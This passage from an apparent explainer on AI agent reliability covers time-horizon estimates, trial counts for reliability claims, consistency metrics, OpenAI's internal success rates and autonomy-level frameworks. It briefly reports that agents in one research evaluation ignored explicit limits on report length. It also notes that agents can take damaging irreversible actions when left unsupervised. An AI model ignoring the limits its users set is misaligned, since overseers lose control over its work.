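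For a varied stream of jobs like METR's tasks, the deployer needs only the success curve across tasks, whatever causes its shape. The dispute over the cause matters more to someone deciding whether to break up a long job. If the hazard rises within tasks, restarting the agent from a checked intermediate result should reduce failures. If the hazard falls, restarting returns the agent to the early part of a run, where the hazard is highest. Current evidence leans against a falling hazard, but it is too weak to base a policy on.

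Agreement between runs also affects pass^k. Zhao cites an estimate by Merlet Echavarría that the horizon at which four runs all succeed half the time is about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. For the 16-hour agent, that horizon would be nearly 7 hours, compared with 4 hours if all tasks of the same length were equally hard and the hazard were constant.

### How uncertain is the 80% horizon?

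At 80% reliability, the three formulas differ by only about a factor of two, but the 50% horizon they start from is uncertain. In a January 2026 note on limitations, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. With β = 0.8, this converts to an 80% horizon of 51 minutes, with an interval from 19 minutes to 3.6 hours that doesn't include any uncertainty in β.

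β varies between models too. Zhao's fit to the newer METR data gives about 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6. With that value, the invented agent's 80% horizon falls from 2.8 hours to 1.6 hours, and its 99% horizon falls from 3 minutes to 29 seconds.

A larger disagreement concerns what an 80% horizon should measure. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model in which tasks that take humans the same time can differ in difficulty. In that model, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times longer. An 80% horizon could then be the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it has that chance on a task picked at random. The random-task horizon is shorter, because at high success rates hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones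 can raise it. Deployers need the random-task horizon unless they already know that the job is of average difficulty for its length.

Moss estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 80% success as 21 minutes for the average task and 0.8 minutes for a random one. METR had published 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% figures overstated current ability by roughly a factor of ten. A METR researcher replied under the post that METR's curve already includes every run on every task, so it is closer to the random-task horizon than Moss had claimed. Moss accepted that the post had misdescribed METR's method, but not that METR's curve fully captures the differences between tasks.

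A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suggested that these results probably differed from Moss's because Moss had treated researchers' guesses of human time like times from real attempts. An error in a guess then looks like a difference in difficulty, which shortens the random-task horizon. For one recent model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's random-task figure was 5 minutes and METR's was 42. Twice METR's figure would be 84 minutes, about 17 times Moss's.

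METR's March note found that the choice of curve had smaller but still considerable effects. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The log-logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, yet agents occasionally fail them. Even a few such failures make the fitted curve flatter, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon.

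To show the size of this effect, METR counted all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though none of its results had become worse.

Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. After a rough correction for these errors, five ways of fitting the curve give Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of between 1 hour 14 minutes and 1 hour 30 minutes. The narrow range is encouraging, but METR warns against relying on the numbers, because the correction adds more noise to the data and then extrapolates back to zero noise.

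Nguyen and Fithian's curves let difficulty rise unevenly with the time a task takes a human. They predicted held-out results better than a log-logistic curve did, near both the 50% and the 80% success level. Much of the improvement came from older models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the curves nearly coincided, so this correction hardly changes the 50% or 80% horizon of a current agent.

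The relationship between task length and difficulty may matter more at higher success rates, because the conversion then gives much shorter tasks. On the log-logistic curve in the example, success rises from 94% on 30-minute tasks to 99% on 3-minute tasks, but the gain would be much smaller if difficulty is as flat over that range as Nguyen and Fithian found.

All these estimates use METR's tasks, and none of the corrections accounts for how a company's own work differs from them. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, OpenAI's 80% horizon on its internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If a deployer extrapolates the 50% horizon to a future model and then converts it to 80%, the difference between METR's tasks and its own work adds further uncertainty to the result.

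### Why nobody can publish a 99% horizon yet

Any of the formulas will produce a 99% horizon, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumed curve. METR's note on limitations estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. If the tasks ran from 1 minute to 32 hours and each range covered one doubling, that would be about 3,300 tasks. METR has about 230, from one second to 30 hours.

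With few tasks, chance hides the difference between a good agent and a slightly worse one. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a 74% chance of passing 30 tasks without a failure. One that succeeds 98% of the time fails twice as often but still has a 55% chance. With 300 tasks, the chances fall to about 5% and 0.2%, and the number of failures begins to help distinguish the two agents.

Running the same 30 tasks ten times each is no substitute for testing more, different tasks. In most cases, repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail, so the evaluator usually learns nothing new from another run. The tasks also have to be varied enough to include whatever would make the agent fail in real use. An agent that fails only when a file has an unusual date format will pass every task in a collection without such files.

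Measuring a 99% horizon would also require tasks and scoring with an error rate far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks are impossible because of a broken test, no agent can score above 98%, so every model's estimated 99% horizon is zero, even though the 50% horizon hardly changes. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, reviewers judged more than a quarter of the tasks broken, though METR's tasks may be much better.

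Agents may also fail occasionally at even the shortest tasks. METR tested a version of its curve that caps the success rate at 99.5%, a limit inspired by research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. In the example, this cap would cut the log-logistic 99% horizon from about 3 minutes to 1.3 minutes and barely change the 50% horizon. There would be no 99.9% horizon, because no task would be short enough for the agent to reach that success rate.

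A 50% horizon can still help a deployer reject a job that needs 99% reliability. The invented agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, but all three curves put its 99% horizon below 15 minutes, which is a good reason not to trust it with a four-hour job at that standard. For a five-minute job, the constant-hazard, log-logistic and Weibull curves give success rates of 99.6%, 98.5% and 97.1%. Because the curves disagree about whether the agent reaches 99%, the deployer has to test it on the job itself to find out.

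## Testing the agent on the work it will do

A company can find out how often an agent mishandles refunds by giving it several hundred of last month's requests and counting the mistakes. This avoids most of the guesswork in applying a published time horizon to its own work, because the test uses the company's own jobs, software and standard of success. But the test jobs have to resemble future work, and there must be enough of them to support the company's claims.

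### Choosing and scoring the jobs

The best sample is a random one from the work the agent will receive, including muddled requests and jobs that people gave up on. If a manager picks jobs that look suitable for an agent, the results apply only to jobs like those. Changing the sample also changes what a test measures. When METR expanded its task collection in January 2026, it thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, which would mean its time horizons now measured something slightly different. An agent's results on refunds in January, when many people return presents, may be poor evidence of how it will handle refunds in July.

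Past jobs are convenient tests because the company knows how they turned out, but the agent must not be able to look up the answer. For the library upgrade, the company can restore the program as it was before an earlier upgrade and delete the later history. It can't reuse an old market report as a test so easily, because the model's training data may include what the market did next.

The agent can instead write its report while an analyst works on the same question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, who tested agents on unpublished research, call this a shadow evaluation. Their essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, shows the value of reading the logs. The team spent over 100 hours on this, but found that both agents had stopped with more than half of their model credit unspent and had ignored explicit limits on the paper's length. The company should give its reviewers both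 reports without saying which one the agent wrote, so that knowing this doesn't affect their judgement.

The company should group the jobs by kind and by how long they take its own staff, since an average over all jobs can hide a group that the agent nearly always fails. Each run needs a fresh copy of the files and accounts, with payments going to a test system. The score should depend on the final result, such as whether the right customer received the right amount, and not on the agent's statement that it issued the refund. It also helps to record what each failure would have cost, because a simple count treats overpaying by $5 the same as sending $5,000 to a stranger.

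Whenever a person steps in, the company should log when, why and for how long. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. If an agent finishes 60% of its jobs but a person stepped in on half of those, only 30% of its jobs are evidence that it can work unsupervised. The share it could finish alone may be higher, because people sometimes interrupt an agent that would have recovered. A company can learn how often this happens by letting some runs finish without intervention, which is safe on a test copy.

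The records also have to show exactly what produced each result. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) compared two agent systems, OpenClaw and NanoBot, but its main records lacked complete software versions and model settings. A second, more detailed set of records differed from the first on some outcomes.

### How many trials are enough

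If an agent fails each job with probability q, it completes n independent jobs without a failure with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If all n jobs succeed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of q that makes this probability 5%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n. About 300 trials without a failure therefore support a claim of 99% reliability.

The table applies the exact version of this calculation to the required reliabilities worked out earlier.

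| Claim | Required reliability | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library upgrade, with check | 41% | 4 | 6 |
| Library upgrade, no check | 81% | 15 | 24 |
| Customer refund, with check | 88.3% | 25 | 39 |
| Market report, no check | 92.2% | 37 | 59 |
| Customer refund, no check | 95.2% | 61 | 97 |
| Any job at 99% | 99% | 299 | 473 |

An agent that only just meets the requirement will almost always fail a test that allows no failures. Even a 99.5% reliable agent has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, and a 99.9% reliable one has a 74% chance. It is therefore better to plan a test that allows some failures. If the refund agent errs 3% of the time, it is good enough to work without a check, but it has only a 16% chance of handling 61 requests without a mistake. If it makes 15 mistakes in 500 requests, however,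 the upper bound on its error rate is about 4.6%, just below the 4.8% that the company can accept. At $0.10 for each run and $1 for each review, that test costs $550.

These calculations assume that the scorer notices every mistake. If the scorer misses a fifth of them, as the refund reviewer does, the company needs 375 trials in which the scorer finds no mistakes to support a claim of 99%. The company should therefore score tests more carefully than it reviews everyday work, for example by having two people judge each result.

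A sample with no failures is weaker evidence about each type of case in it than about the whole. If only 30 of 300 failure-free trials involved damaged goods, the failure rate on damaged goods could still be almost 10%. A company also shouldn't keep adjusting the agent and rerunning the test until it passes. An agent with an unacceptable 4.8% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing the 61-trial test once, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tests. Each new version needs a fresh sample, and a pass after many attempts is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

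Comparing two agents also takes many trials. Salman and colleagues ran OpenClaw and NanoBot once on each of 100 prompts. OpenClaw fully completed 31 and NanoBot 25. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 3 points in NanoBot's favour to 15 in OpenClaw's, so they could not say which was better. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so establishing a six-point difference would have taken about 225 prompts.

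Repeated runs of the same job add less information the more closely their results agree. Suppose a company tests an agent on 60 refunds, five times each, and the correlation between runs of the same refund is 0.5, where 0 means the runs are unrelated and 1 means they always agree. The 300 runs then give an estimate of the success rate only as precise as running 300 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 100, different refunds once each.

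### Why repeat a job at all

Two agents can each complete half of a company's jobs but differ in consistency. The first has a 50% chance of success on every job, while the second always succeeds on half of the jobs and always fails on the rest. With one run of each job, both score about 50%. With four runs, their pass^4 scores, the share of jobs on which all four runs succeed, are about 6% (0.5⁴) for the first and 50% for the second.

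The consistent agent is easier to deploy safely, as long as the company can tell which jobs it will fail. If the agent always handles late deliveries correctly but always misjudges damaged goods, the company can give it the late deliveries and send the damaged goods to a person. The erratic agent is as likely to fail as to succeed on even the most routine request. But if the consistent agent's failures have nothing visible in common, it is just as risky as the erratic one on a new job.

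The erratic agent is better when results are easy to check accurately and a failed attempt does no harm, because it has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts.

Real agents fall between these extremes, as Merlet Echavarría's estimate for METR's tasks suggested. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an older result from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks in a single run but only 25% of them eight times in a row. If it had had a 61% chance of completing each task, it would have completed only 2% of them eight times in a row, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

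Newer models are still inconsistent on hard tasks. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) tests whether agents can work out how a circuit behaves by experimenting on its pins. Of the 18 tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed 5 in both of two runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 6. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max had similar scores from one run to the next, but only because both scores were near zero, so their consistency has no practical value.

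An agent's reliability can also depend on what the task demands. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analysis, labels its tasks by whether the agent should go ahead, divert or stop. GLM-5.3-Flash got 54% of 48 "go" tasks right at least once in three attempts but only 31% right every time, and it was even less reliable on "stop" tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 was more reliable on "stop" tasks than on "go" tasks. An organisation that tests only jobs the agent should complete won't learn whether the agent reliably stops when it should.

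Three to five runs per job are usually enough to reveal such patterns, but not to certify that the agent is reliable on any one job. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of clinical agents, concludes that one run can show whether an agent was right but not whether it is consistent. Four correct runs in a row don't prove consistency either, because an agent that succeeds half the time will produce them about 6% of the time. If the agent seems dependable on late deliveries, the next step is to try it on many more of them.

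### Reliability apart from the success rate

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, adapt ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other industries in which failures can be catastrophic. They measure four aspects of an agent's behaviour, using twelve metrics:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost similar amounts.
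- Robustness is how well the success rate holds up when a tool times out, data arrives in another format or someone rewords the request.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and whether it is more confident when it is right.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm results.

The paper applies these metrics to 15 models on two benchmarks. Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability improved only a little, and the leading developers' models had similar scores. The paper calls consistency and predictability the most urgent areas for research. It leaves safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would have an excellent average.

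The metrics are meant to be independent of the success rate, so the finding doesn't mean that agents fail nearly as often as they did two years ago. Outcome consistency, for example, is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. The consistent agent described above scores 1, and so does an agent that fails every task. The erratic agent should score 0, but with four runs per task it would score 0.25 on average by chance. Robustness is the success rate under disturbance divided by the normal rate. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75, while one that stays at 20% scores a perfect 1. A deployer should therefore look at these scores alongside the success rate.

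Predictability may be the most immediately useful of the four. Suppose the refund agent is confident about 80% of requests and right about 99% of those, but right about only 70% of the rest. Its overall success rate is 93.2%, too low for unchecked work. If it passes the doubtful requests to a person, its 99% success rate on the remaining requests meets the 95.2% requirement. This works only if the local test confirms that the agent's confidence predicts its accuracy.

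### What happens as jobs get longer

Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 tasks that take people anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours. Each model attempted every task three times with each of two versions of the surrounding software, for 23,392 runs in total. On software tasks, the average score, which gives credit for partly finished work, fell from 0.90 for the shortest tasks to 0.44 for the longest. On document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The ranking of the models also changed between medium and very long tasks, so a company that picks an agent by its performance on half-hour jobs may pick the wrong one for three-hour jobs.

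Giving the agents a memory of earlier steps didn't help any of the ten models on long tasks. The strongest models had the most "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress and, for example, repeats the same actions. These occurred in up to 19% of their runs. The paper attributes them to ambitious strategies that go wrong. The detector flags a sudden increase in the variety of an agent's tool use over a few steps, so it might also flag some sensible changes of plan. The task lengths are estimates, checked on a sample against the researchers' own working times.

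In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on shorter and longer versions of the same tasks, the kind of comparison Zhao had called for. The tasks were artificial, such as updating account balances or following a chain in which each link reveals the next. Qwen2.5-72B always completed chains of two and four links, but its success rate fell to 87% at eight links and 13% at sixteen. No model exceeded 33% at sixteen. A test that stopped at four links would not have shown this decline, so a local test should include jobs as long as the longest the agent will receive.

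The evidence for the decline is more convincing than Mittal's explanation of it. Mittal says success mostly follows a geometric law, meaning the risk of failure is the same at every step. That doesn't fit Qwen's results. If a constant risk left 13% success at sixteen links, it would leave 36% at eight, but Qwen achieved 87%. Mittal also reports that the risk rises during a run, citing a fall in accuracy per step from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. But a wrong account balance stays wrong in later steps, so accuracy would fall even if the chance of a new mistake stayed the same.

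More fundamentally, the paper predicts 42% success on eight-step tasks by applying the geometric law to an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61⁸ is only 2%. Averaging over strong and weak models might produce the higher number, but then 0.61 doesn't describe any of them. The models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were also small or old. The published rates suggest only about 15 runs for each chain length, and the budget ran out before the longest chains were tested.

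It is still worth checking locally how shortening the history an agent can see affects its success. Companies often do this to save money, and in Mittal's study success fell faster with task length when the models saw a shortened history than when they saw all of it.

### What AI companies find on their own work

OpenAI has published the most detailed results from real work. It used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded in sessions with its researchers. In September the company counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine. Its November update estimates how often the agents succeeded without human intervention. The last two rows of the table come from a log-logistic curve drawn through the two success rates and are not OpenAI's figures. The curve treats the tasks in the two bands as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, respectively.

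| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, but the 80% horizon barely moved. The 80% horizon is also more sensitive to small changes in the measured rates, because it lies far below the measured bands while the 50% horizon is near them. If the October rate for the longer band were three points higher or lower, the 50% horizon would stay between 2.0 and 2.3 hours, but the 80% horizon could be anywhere from 6 to 28 minutes.

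The trend also has a problem that more data wouldn't fix. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed the tasks they give agents. If they handed over harder work as the agents improved, the agents' ability grew faster than these figures suggest.

### Naam's case against the benchmark charts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that such data show the benchmark charts badly misrepresent real work. He puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes for Google's internal tasks and 16 minutes for OpenAI's. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI, and Naam says the gap is growing.

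The benchmark horizons in this comparison are themselves extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of model ability, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. This gives roughly 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam shows is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is still 15 times the OpenAI figure he compares with the 9-hour estimate, though Claude Mythos Preview is older than the agents OpenAI was using in October.

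Some of the gap was expected. Naam acknowledges that METR knew experts could work perhaps ten times as fast as its human testers, and that the forecasters he criticises had warned that benchmarks differ from real work. METR's own staff were 5 to 18 times as fast as newcomers. If company researchers are too, the 33-fold gap would shrink to between 2-fold and 7-fold. At 50% success, the 12-hour benchmark horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is only about five times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's data, although the newer agents at OpenAI would presumably have a longer benchmark horizon.

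The two kinds of data also count success differently. METR's agents work alone until they finish, while OpenAI's researchers can interrupt at any time, and an interrupted run doesn't count as unaided even if the agent would have recovered. But OpenAI's researchers also choose what to delegate and probably avoid jobs that look hopeless, which raises the success rate. The classifier may also count faulty work as successful. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

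The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, written before Naam's post, interprets the evidence from inside AI companies very differently from Naam. He relies on METR, which investigated Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI-assisted research. Naam mentions a similar estimate but cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending could explain much of the increase. The two writers are partly discussing different things. An agent that fails half of its tasks can still speed up research if people can quickly repair or redo the failures, but it isn't ready to work unsupervised.

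Naam's argument gives deployers a good reason not to plan around a benchmark horizon, but a single horizon from real work can mislead them too. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, 35% of those involving launching them, and 25% of those involving writing code to run finished models for users. Mixing such different work flattens the success curve, which makes the 80% horizon very short. A deployer who saw only the 16-minute figure might keep the agents away from all long tasks, even though they may already be nearly dependable enough to monitor training runs.

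## Choosing an autonomy level

An organisation that knows how often an agent succeeds still has to decide what the agent may do alone. Many governance frameworks express that decision as an autonomy level. By mid-2026 there were at least five autonomy scales for AI agents, and the same arrangement can rank at the bottom of one and in the upper half of another, so a level means little unless the organisation also names the scale.

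Such scales are much older than language models. Sheridan and Verplank wrote about dividing control between people and computers in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. The best-known scale today is J3016, a standard for automated driving from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE). It runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. At Level 2 the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road at all times. Reavis (2026), who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, modeled his own scale on J3016 in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*. He values J3016 because carmakers, insurers and regulators all understand its levels the same way and can match their requirements to them.

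The driving analogy fails in several ways. Zheng and colleagues object that scales borrowed from driving combine what a system can do and what it may do on a single scale. In a company, permission depends heavily on the setting, so the same agent may need different levels in two departments. Cars also all do the same kind of job with similar stakes, while agents may do anything from summarising meetings to moving money. Nobody can review a drive before it happens, but an engineer can reject an agent's code before anyone uses it. A driving scale therefore doesn't account for checking the finished result, which is one of the main ways people supervise agents.

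*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) describes six levels of autonomy for AI, from no AI to a fully autonomous agent, and says that growing capability makes the higher levels possible. Later scales tie autonomy less closely to capability.

### Levels named for the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The user may be a person or another agent. Each of their five levels is named for what the user does:

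- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans the work, and the agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves its suggestion.
- **Level 2, collaborator.** The user and the agent both plan and do parts of the work. The user can edit the agent's part or take it over at any time.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent plans and does most of the work but asks for the user's expertise and preferences. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over.
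- **Level 4, approver.** The agent involves the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password or is about to do something consequential. The user can specify beforehand which actions need approval.
- **Level 5, observer.** The user can read the agent's logs and switch it off, but can't influence the work in any other way.

To show that the autonomy level is a design choice, Feng and colleagues describe one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and request. The user wants a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the agent suggests search terms and summarises what the user opens. At level 2, the user might analyse the data and leave the reading to the agent. At level 3, the agent asks which parts of the literature to explore further. At level 4, it chooses a format for the report and asks only for confirmation, and at level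 5 it delivers the report without asking first.

The example shows that a developer can build the same agent at any level, but not which level produces the best report. Feng and colleagues offer only general advice on that. They consider level 1 well suited to expert work where mistakes have serious consequences or someone must be accountable, and level 4 to work with many small, low-stakes decisions. They also warn that users at level 4 may lose interest and approve things without thinking. A company may also keep an agent at level 1 or 2 because its staff need to practice their skills.

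### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body should certify the highest level at which an agent can operate. The body could be a government institute, a nonprofit such as METR or a private company. A developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent stays at or below a particular level. The body would run its own private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes. The certificate would cover one set of models, prompts and tools in one environment. A developer who gave the agent a tool for editing databases, for example, would have to renew the certificate, though renewal might be faster for a minor update.

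Certificates could help developers combine agents from different companies. A group of only level 1 agents would do nothing, because each would be waiting for instructions, while a group of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it. Certificates could also help evaluators decide what to test, such as long-term planning in a level 4 agent, or whether a level 2 agent asks for help at the right moments.

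A certificate would be less useful to a deployer for judging risk. Feng and colleagues themselves note that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval. The certifying body also wouldn't know how much a mistake would harm a particular customer. An operator can also change an agent's permissions for each task and tool, so the certified setup may not be the one in use.

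Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level with an *assisted evaluation*. The evaluator chooses a success threshold and first runs the agent with no help. If it reaches the threshold on all the main tasks, it counts as level 5. If not, the evaluator repeats the test with a user who gives approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. The least help the agent needs to succeed determines its level. Evaluators can save money by starting at the level they expect.

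This would be a useful way to learn how much help an agent needs. A deployer could set the threshold at the reliability the job requires, which is 95.2% for the hypothetical refund without a check. Supporting the claim that an agent meets this threshold takes at least 61 requests without a mistake, so five rounds would take at least 305 runs, most of them with a person standing by.

But the evaluation doesn't measure what the certificate is supposed to guarantee. An agent that fails half of its tasks when it works alone, yet never asks for help, would miss the threshold for level 5 even though it behaves like a level 5 agent. A certificate that caps an agent at level 4 should instead be based on tests of whether it reliably stops and asks before consequential actions.

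### Permission below capability

In their ExxonMobil framework, Zheng and colleagues use one scale for what an agent may do and another for what it can do. They give the permission levels informal names that describe how closely people are involved.

| Level | Allowed autonomy (A) | Capability (C) | Example of the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Hands on": the agent does one bounded task when a person calls it | Recognises patterns and returns results | Pattern-recognition model |
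| 2 | "Instructions on": the agent advises and people act | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Forecasting |
| 3 | "Eyes on": the agent carries out multi-step work under supervision | Plans and uses tools to complete tasks that people define | AI data analysis |
| 4 | "Mind on": people set goals and limits but don't approve steps | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Advanced coding agents |
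| 5 | "Mind off": people set policies and the agent makes the decisions | Runs and adapts whole operations | Self-running supply chain |

At A3, a person must approve each action unless the agent can reverse it or the organisation has some other way to limit the damage. Zheng and colleagues consider a coding agent's commit, which saves a change while keeping the old versions, to be reversible, but not a command to an industrial chemical process. At A4, the agent may take irreversible actions alone, so failures tend to come from badly specified goals and limits. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay between A1 and A3.

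In the decision flowchart, an agent's A level can't be higher than its C level, so a C4 agent can have at most A4. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable, given the potential impact and the safeguards. If it isn't, they lower the A level, stopping at A1. An application that is too risky even at A1 should not be used without a redesign.

Their data-engineering system, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data, shows how this works. A supervising agent passes each request to one or more of four specialised agents. Each specialist has only C3 capability, but when asked to "find and fix data gaps", the whole system can locate the gaps, diagnose the cause and start a repair job. Zheng and colleagues therefore rate the system C4, a level that reviewing each specialist separately would have missed. It falls short of C5 because it doesn't continuously monitor itself and adapt.

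The ceiling was therefore A4, but the company chose A3 because an unsupervised repair job could damage other systems or waste computing power. Staff can check and reverse the repairs. Each specialist works in chains of only three or four steps, because language models are less reliable over longer ones. The system also limits how often an agent can repeat a loop and keeps a record that nobody can alter.

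Zheng and colleagues say that A2 would have worked too, with the agent recommending repairs and people carrying them out. The company could start at A2, move to A3 as its tools for undoing repairs improve, and return to A2 if conditions change. It could do this without reassessing the agent's capability, which is the main practical advantage of having two scales. A4 was ruled out because the company would not accept that much delegation on a platform its production work depends on, however capable the agent was.

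The flowchart has no numerical standard for acceptable risk and relies on the company's existing questionnaires, so another organisation could follow the same steps and reach a different level. Its capability ceiling is also doubtful for simple systems. A pattern-recognition model is rated C1 and should act only when a person calls it, yet banks let such models decline suspicious card payments without asking anyone. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a less capable agent can work autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks. A general rating of a model's reasoning is a poor guide to how often it is right about card payments, which is what matters to the bank.

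### Levels defined by approval

Reavis builds his scale mostly around the point at which a person gives approval:

- **Level 0:** The AI provides information and people take every action.
- **Level 1:** The AI acts, but a person approves each action first.
- **Level 2:** A person approves a plan or a batch of work, which the AI then carries out.
- **Level 3:** The AI decides within set boundaries and passes anything beyond them to a person. It might approve expenses up to $1,000, for example.
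- **Level 4:** The AI works across a broad area while people watch for anomalies.
- **Level 5:** The AI sets its own goals and may change its own behaviour.

Higher levels need more senior approval. The business owner might authorise level 1, while level 3 might need a formal review board and level 4 an executive who accepts the risk in writing. This gives a team a reason not to ask for more autonomy than it needs. Reavis also insists that software enforce the limits. A rule that an agent may change only test systems won't protect the live ones if the agent has their passwords. He published the scale to invite discussion and said he was unsure whether the field needed it.

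The consultancy Gartner uses four levels, which IT-Online described in May 2026. An agent at level 1, "observe", can only read data and answer the person who asked. At level 2, "advise", it drafts or recommends and people act. At level 3 it acts after a person approves each action, and at level 4 it acts alone within limits while people review exceptions and logs. Gartner predicts that 40% of enterprises will demote or shut down autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps they discover only after something goes wrong. The published account gives no basis for that figure. Gartner also warns, more plausibly, that heavy controls on simple agents slow people down and tempt them to use unapproved tools.

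### Official guidance and law

Singapore has published some of the most detailed official guidance. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, reached version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It adapts the scale by Feng and colleagues into four levels:

- The agent proposes, and a person approves every action.
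- The agent and a person work together, with approval at significant steps.
- The agent works alone, and a person approves only critical steps or steps in after failures.
- The agent works without approval, and a person may audit it afterwards.

IMDA treats autonomy as one of several things that determine risk. A mistake does more damage if the agent works in a field with little tolerance for error, has access to sensitive data, can change records or takes actions that are hard to reverse. A mistake is more likely if the agent makes its own plans, the task has many steps, the agent reads untrusted material from the web or several agents interact. IMDA considers an action hard to reverse if it creates obligations for others, as signing a contract does.

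One example in the guidance is Dayos, a company that automates office work and uses an agent for its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the solution. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't show that the company chose the right levels. Dayos calls the password resets fully automated, but the employee who made the request confirms what the agent proposes, so they are unsupervised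 only in the sense that no engineer approves them.

The guidance is unclear about whether a person should approve every refund. Version 1.0, which IMDA published in January, recommends human approval before irreversible actions and lists payments among them. Both versions also describe agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 refunds a month, treating every payment as irreversible would mean reviewing every refund, which costs $4,440 more overall than reviewing only the flagged 10%. A threshold is more sensible for refunds, as long as the company checks that its rule flags the right ones.

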